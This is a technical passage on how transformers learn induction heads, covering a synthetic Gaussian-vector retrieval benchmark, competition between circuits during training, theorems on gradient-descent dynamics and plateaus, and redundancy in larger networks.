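The trigger task mixes retrieval with memorized statistics. Gonon and colleagues designed their benchmark to remove the memorized part. The context is a list of $T$ random vectors $e_1, \dots, e_T$ with independent Gaussian coordinates. The benchmark picks a hidden position $t_0$ at random and generates a query and a target:

$$e = C e_{t_0} + \text{noise}, \qquad v = W_V e_{t_0+1} + \text{noise}.$$

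The query $e$ is a noisy copy of the hidden vector, and the network must output $v$, a fixed linear function of the vector that came next. No pair recurs from one sequence to the next, and every context vector has the same distribution, so only similarity to the query identifies the match. In a typical setting, the correlation between the query and its match is 0.69. With 16 coordinates, their dot product averages 0.69, while the query's dot products with the other vectors average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.25.

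Gonon and colleagues trained transformers with GPT-2 and Llama 3 architectures, mostly with two layers of nine heads each. In a two-layer Llama 3 model with eight context vectors, the loss stayed flat, then dropped sharply between steps 120 and 200. Over the same steps, heads in the first layer developed high previous-token scores and heads in the second layer developed high induction scores. Models with 4, 8, 16 and 32 layers went through the same change. In harder settings, with longer contexts or weaker correlations, the drop came later and was more gradual, but both scores were high whenever a model solved the task.

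Single-layer models never solved the benchmark, although some of their head scores rose a little. A one-layer network could use repeated outputs to reach about 55% on the trigger task, but this benchmark has no similar shortcut. The failure is consistent with the view that a key must contain the preceding token, but it does not illustrate the INDEX bound. In the smallest setting, the context holds eight vectors of 16 numbers, or 4,096 bits at 32 bits per number. Nine heads that each return 32 numbers can deliver 9,216 bits, so the counting argument does not rule out a one-layer solution. As with the trigger task, the experiment shows only what training found, usually within 1,000 steps.

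The researchers also tested whether the learned heads work on other data. They froze the pretrained model except for its input and output embeddings, which they trained on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. Each sequence shows two images with labels, then repeats one of the images and asks for its label. The labels change from sequence to sequence, so the network has to read them from the context. The pretrained model reached 90% accuracy with at most a third of the computation used by a model trained from scratch. This is good evidence that its heads match and copy in general, though guessing between the two labels would already give 50% accuracy.

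Recurrent, state-space and convolutional models of similar size ended with much higher losses than the transformers, even with 30 times as many training steps. A recurrent layer can do induction over a few symbols by keeping a table of which symbol followed which. The vectors here never repeat, so the layer's fixed-size state would have to hold the whole context.

### Competing circuits

A network can often reduce its loss in more than one way, and these alternatives affect one another during training. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) describes this competition in attention-only transformers. In its tasks, the network sees a list of short blocks of tokens and has to complete the last one. Induction, longer contexts and chains of lookups all fit this form.

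They prove that the key-query and output matrices need only a few basic operations, such as "match a position with the one before it" or "match a token with what the first-layer head copied". If the weights start as a combination of these operations, gradient descent with unlimited data keeps them that way. This is because relabeling the tokens or shifting the blocks leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, so the average gradient cannot favor a particular token or position.

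Two layers with one head each have 28 operations: 4 in the first layer, 16 in the second and 8 at the output. The theorem doesn't prove that weights that start elsewhere will move toward combinations of these operations, but the weights of trained networks did in the experiments.

Learning concentrated on four of the 28 numbers. Three of them form the induction head, and the fourth stores pairs that go together throughout the training data. When Musat and colleagues allowed only these four to change, training followed nearly the same course as in the full network.

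The memorized pairs came first and slowed down the induction head. Let $f_r$ be the share of queries with rare tokens, which the network cannot memorize, and $f_v$ the share of the remaining queries whose partner in the sequence differs from the usual one. Once the network has memorized the usual pairs, the gradient for the induction head is multiplied by approximately

$$f_r + (1 - f_r)\, f_v .$$

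If $f_r$ is 5% and $f_v$ is 10%, the induction head gets 14.5% of its original gradient. The rest of the data no longer produces any loss, so it doesn't train the model to use the context. This fits the weaker learning that Bietti and colleagues saw with bigram outputs. If the relevant pair appears $b$ times in a long context, however, the gradient for the induction head is about $b$ times as large.

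With three layers, several induction heads are possible. Musat and colleagues trained a three-layer network with one head per layer on ordinary induction. Its previous-token head and induction head can be in layers 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3, and training ended with one or another of these circuits depending on the random starting weights. (Gonon and colleagues state that the two heads must be in consecutive layers, but the circuit in layers 1 and 3 shows otherwise, because the residual stream keeps the copied token until layer 3 reads it.)

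Musat and colleagues varied two of the starting weights to see what determines the outcome. One sets how strongly layer 2 matches what layer 1 copied, and the other sets how strongly layer 3 matches what layer 2 copied.

| Layers of the winning circuit | Starting weights that favored it |
|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | A strong link from layer 2 to layer 3 |
| 1 and 3 | A strong link from layer 1 to layer 2, which this circuit does not use |
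| 1 and 2 | Strong links both from layer 1 to layer 2 and from layer 2 to layer 3 |

The circuit with the largest starting weights therefore does not always win. Musat and colleagues explain this by saying that some circuits cooperate and others conflict. The two circuits that begin in layer 1 help each other because they share the same previous-token head. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 uses the layer 2 head for copying, which conflicts with using it for induction. A strong link from layer 2 to layer 3 supports that circuit, which holds back the one in layers 1 and 3 and gives the one in layers 1 and 2 a chance to form. The boundaries between outcomes were sharp for the conflicting circuits and gradual for the two that cooperate. Plots of 12 training runs appeared to support the explanation, although the experiment varied only two numbers in a small network.

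### What gradient descent provably finds

The constructions and lower bounds concern the best weights a network could have. Theorems about training must also describe how the weights change from their starting values. To make this possible to analyze, they assume a simplified network, dataset or training procedure. None of the theorems below covers ordinary training, in which all the weights of a two-layer transformer start at random values and change together.

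| Result | What training changes | Main simplifications | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bietti and colleagues | $W_O^2$, then $W_K^2$, then $W_K^1$, one step each | One trigger per sequence, unlimited data, fixed embeddings | Each matrix stores its predicted pairs |
| *What One Cannot, Two Can* | First-layer position scores, then the sharpness of the second layer | Chains of order 1, with the rest of the network already correct | The loss approaches the optimum for long sequences |
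| Wang and colleagues | One number in the first layer, then five in the second | Each token is a single Gaussian number | A plateau comes before the induction head |
| Gonon and colleagues | One key-query matrix | Previous-token head and values already correct | If the loss reaches zero under certain conditions, attention keeps getting sharper |

The steps in Theorem 3 of Bietti and colleagues follow the order they found in their freezing experiments. The intermediate stages show why a network with two correct matrices can still fail. After the step on $W_O^2$, predictions are still close to random. After the step on $W_K^2$, the second head attends to positions that contain a copy of the trigger. The first layer still averages over all earlier tokens, so every position from the trigger onward contains such a copy. The most likely prediction is therefore the trigger itself, which appears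 twice among those positions. Only the step on $W_K^1$ confines the copy to the position just after the trigger.

The proof also changes the network to isolate each step. In the step that trains $W_K^2$, the keys contain only what the first layer wrote, and the queries and values contain only the original token and position vectors. In the step that trains $W_K^1$, a linear approximation replaces the second layer's softmax. The assumption of unlimited data seems less serious for $W_O^2$. In a numerical check, Bietti and colleagues found that a one-step estimate could pick out the right pairs after tens of thousands of tokens, and more easily in higher dimensions.

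Theorem 4 of *What One Cannot, Two Can* bounds the trained network's loss but not its weights. For sequences of length $T$ from chains of order 1, the loss exceeds the best possible loss by at most a constant multiple of $T^{-a} \log T$, where the exponent $a > 0$ does not depend on $T$. Training omits layer normalization while adjusting the position scores, then restores it for the second stage. Starting with a correct feed-forward part assumes little for order 1, because the query is just the current token, which the residual stream already carries. For longer contexts, it would assume that the feed-forward layers can already compute the query's window from the key's.

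Wang and colleagues follow the entire course of training, for a network that must output two numbers. One is the token two places before the last, which a head can find by position alone. The other is the softmax average that defines their version of induction. The factor $\alpha^{\star}$ sets the weight of the position part relative to the induction part. The first layer trains alone until it attends only to the previous token. The second layer then goes through four phases:

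1. The network learns at least 99% of the position part in a time that does not depend on the sequence length, while the loss on the induction part falls by at most 1%.
2. The induction part stays on a plateau.
3. The induction part emerges, and its loss falls by 99%.
4. Both parts converge.

The plateau lasts for a time of order

$$\frac{(1+\alpha^{\star})^2\, L\, \log(1/\sigma)}{w^{\star 2}},$$

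where $L$ is the sequence length, $\sigma$ the size of the starting weights and $w^{\star}$ the matching weight in the target. Doubling the length thus doubles the plateau, and so does reducing the starting weights from 0.01 to 0.0001.

The delay arises because the matching score multiplies a query weight by a key weight. When both are small, each gets a small gradient, so they grow exponentially from a tiny value. In Wang and colleagues' example, the matching weight has to grow from 0.01 to 0.49. At a steady exponential rate, it reaches half its final value only after about four fifths of the growth period. The position score avoids this delay because it depends directly on a single number. The exponential growth makes the drop in loss sudden. This suddenness doesn't follow from the theorem's time estimates, which are of the same order for the end of the plateau and the end of the drop.

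The target also spreads attention much more evenly than induction on discrete tokens does. With $w^{\star} = 0.49$, a token of size 2 gets only about 1.6 times the attention weight of a token of size 0 when the last token is 1. The network learns a slightly uneven weighted average over the whole sequence, and the theorem does not cover targets that single out one match.

The theorem by Gonon and colleagues addresses sharp attention in a noiseless version of their benchmark, where the query equals the matching vector. They define the max-margin matrix as the smallest key-query matrix for which the right key scores at least 1 higher than every other key in every training sequence. If gradient descent brings the loss to zero and some technical conditions hold, the trained key-query matrix approaches the max-margin matrix in direction, and grows in size in proportion to the logarithm of the number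 of steps.

The smallest margin grows slowly. To leading order, it is $\tfrac12 \ln \tau$ after $\tau$ steps, which is 3.5 after 1,000 steps and 6.9 after a million. The construction needs a margin of 18.4 to give one match among a million tokens 99% of the attention. However, the theorem describes plain gradient descent, while the benchmark experiments used AdamW, which rescales each update. The theorem's conditions are also not guaranteed to hold. In some runs of the simplified model, the matrix came close to the predicted direction but did not reach it before training ended, and Gonon and colleagues could not tell whether it would have with more training.

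### Where larger networks differ

The constructions use the fewest heads that work, but training does not require a network to use so few. Bietti and colleagues trained a two-layer network with four heads in each layer. One first-layer head did most of the previous-token copying, while several second-layer heads shared the induction behavior. In the benchmark of Gonon and colleagues, several of the nine heads in a layer took on the same role. Attention averaged over all nine first-layer heads was concentrated on the previous token, and the second-layer average was concentrated on the tokens that followed earlier copies.

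This redundancy complicates the tests. If several heads copy the previous token, removing one of them may have little effect even though the network depends on the copy, and any single head's matrix may store only some of the pairs. The same mechanism can also appear in different heads in different training runs. Low recall for one matrix therefore doesn't mean that the network lacks the mechanism.

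Trained embeddings seem to matter less, at least in small models. Bietti and colleagues repeated their experiment with all the weights trainable, a nonlinear feed-forward layer and layer normalization. The loss, the accuracy after triggers and the recall measures behaved much as in the simplified network. Here, though, the vectors in the recall formula change during training, so the recall measures show whether the matrix and the embeddings fit together rather than whether the matrix alone has stored the pairs.

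Trained circuits can also contain parts that no minimal construction needs. Musat and colleagues trained deeper attention-only networks on two-hop induction, expressed the weights in terms of their basic operations, and removed every operation that did not affect performance. The remaining operations included the expected chain of attention steps and a few "aiding" operations, which slightly improved accuracy by reducing attention to irrelevant tokens. Removing only whole heads would not reveal these aiding operations.

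The same method becomes harder to apply as networks grow. A query or key can contain information passed through any combination of earlier heads, with at most one head from each layer. With $H$ heads per layer, there are $(H+1)^{\ell-1}$ such routes into layer $\ell$. A two-layer network with one head per layer has two routes into its second layer, while a network with 12 layers of 12 heads has about 1.8 trillion into its last. Most of these routes probably carry little, but searching all the possible operations is infeasible.

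The evidence for large language models is therefore mostly about how heads behave, not about individual weights. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* found that induction heads formed at the same time as a sharp drop in loss in models with 13 million to 13 billion parameters. The small networks of Gonon and colleagues go through the same change in about a minute of training on one graphics card, which makes them convenient for testing explanations. Many tokens in the text that language models learn from are also predictable without the context. The gradient formula of Musat and colleagues implies that memorizing those patterns would delay the induction head, while names and phrases that recur within a document would speed it up.
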